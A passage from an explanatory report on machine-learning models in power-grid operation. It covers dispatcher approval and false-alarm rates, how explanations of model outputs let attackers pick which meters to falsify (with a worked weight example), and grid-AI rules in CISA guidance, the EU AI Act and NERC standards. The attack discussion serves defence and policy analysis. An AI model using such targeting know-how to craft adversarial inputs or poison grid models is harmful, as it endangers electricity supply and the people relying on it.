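CISA advises against letting AI control equipment without a person involved. Operators know things that are not in the model's data, such as planned maintenance or a recent phone call from a substation. CISA also recommends training operators to check a model's output against other sensors and to know what to do if the output is wrong.

Approval takes time, though, and a dispatcher who receives a recommendation every five minutes gets 288 a day, too many to investigate individually. An alarm for suspicious recommendations would help only if false alarms were rare. Wrongly flagging 1% of recommendations would produce more than 1,000 false alarms a year. With one real attack a year, practically every alarm would be false, and the dispatcher would have good reason to stop taking them seriously. CISA therefore tells owners to compare the number of false alarms with how often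 real events occur.

Time pressure is greatest when the grid is already in trouble, which is also when a wrong action does the most harm. A dispatcher may then have to choose between accepting an unexplained recommendation and losing the chance to act. The guidance cites no experiment on how often people catch a bad recommendation under these conditions, and none of the attacks on topology agents described earlier included a dispatcher. How much protection a dispatcher's approval gives is therefore largely unmeasured.

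### How explanations can help attackers

An explanation of a model's output usually identifies the inputs that influenced it most. This can help a dispatcher notice, for example, that a recommendation depends almost entirely on one meter, but an attacker who sees the explanation can also learn which meter to falsify.

In the model with ten weights of 0.5 and 90 weights of 0.05, suppose the attacker can change any ten inputs by 0.02 and knows which direction is harmful. Changing ten inputs chosen at random would move the score by 0.019 on average. If an explanation revealed the ten largest weights, the attacker could change those inputs instead and move the score by 0.1, more than five times as much. The defender needs the same ranking to decide which meters to protect.

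Sánchez and colleagues tested attacks guided by explanations of a model's decisions on intrusion detectors, power-quality classifiers and industrial image recognition. The explanations helped with evasion, data poisoning and copying the model, and guided attacks generally achieved more with fewer changes than unguided ones. They recommend models that rely on many inputs, so that a short list of the most important ones doesn't give an attacker much help. They do not conclude that explanations are inherently insecure.

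The danger depends on who can see the explanations. An attacker who already has the model's parameters can calculate its sensitivities without the explanations. Explanations help an attacker more if they can read reports, logs or a supplier's dashboard but cannot reach the model itself. Operators can therefore show explanations to the dispatcher and restrict access to stored copies. Auditors may still need them, and CISA recommends both asking for explanations and logging a model's inputs and outputs. CISA also considers it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial control.

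### Official guidance and law

The December 2025 guidance from the US, Australian and partner agencies has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the secure development of AI systems.
2. Consider whether AI is the right solution for the task, and manage its data and suppliers.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

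NSA (2025), the US National Security Agency's summary of the guidance, advises using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The full guidance also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. The guidance names prompt injection, data poisoning and adversarial inputs, and recommends regular attempts to attack the AI system. But it sets no minimum level of robustness for models, and all its recommendations are voluntary. CISA adds that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, not industrial control.

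The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This list covers most of the main attacks on trained models, but the article does not prescribe a particular defence or a maximum error under attack.

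The act classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, which could include a tool that protects lines from overload. A forecast that only helps to schedule power plants may not qualify. The act's introductory text also excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so a learned detector of false data might not qualify either, even though attackers have a clear reason to target it.

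The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until the duties apply, grid operators can use Article 15 to see what to prepare for, but it does not bind their suppliers.

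The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid. They require utilities to control access to important systems, assess patches, manage changes to software and consider risks from suppliers. These requirements also apply to a trained model's software and servers if they are part of a system that the standards cover. The CIP-012 standard protects monitoring data sent between control centres, but not data sent from a substation or a weather service. The standards in force in 2025 did not mention adversarial examples or poisoned training data, so a utility could comply while using a model that nobody had tested against an attacker's inputs.
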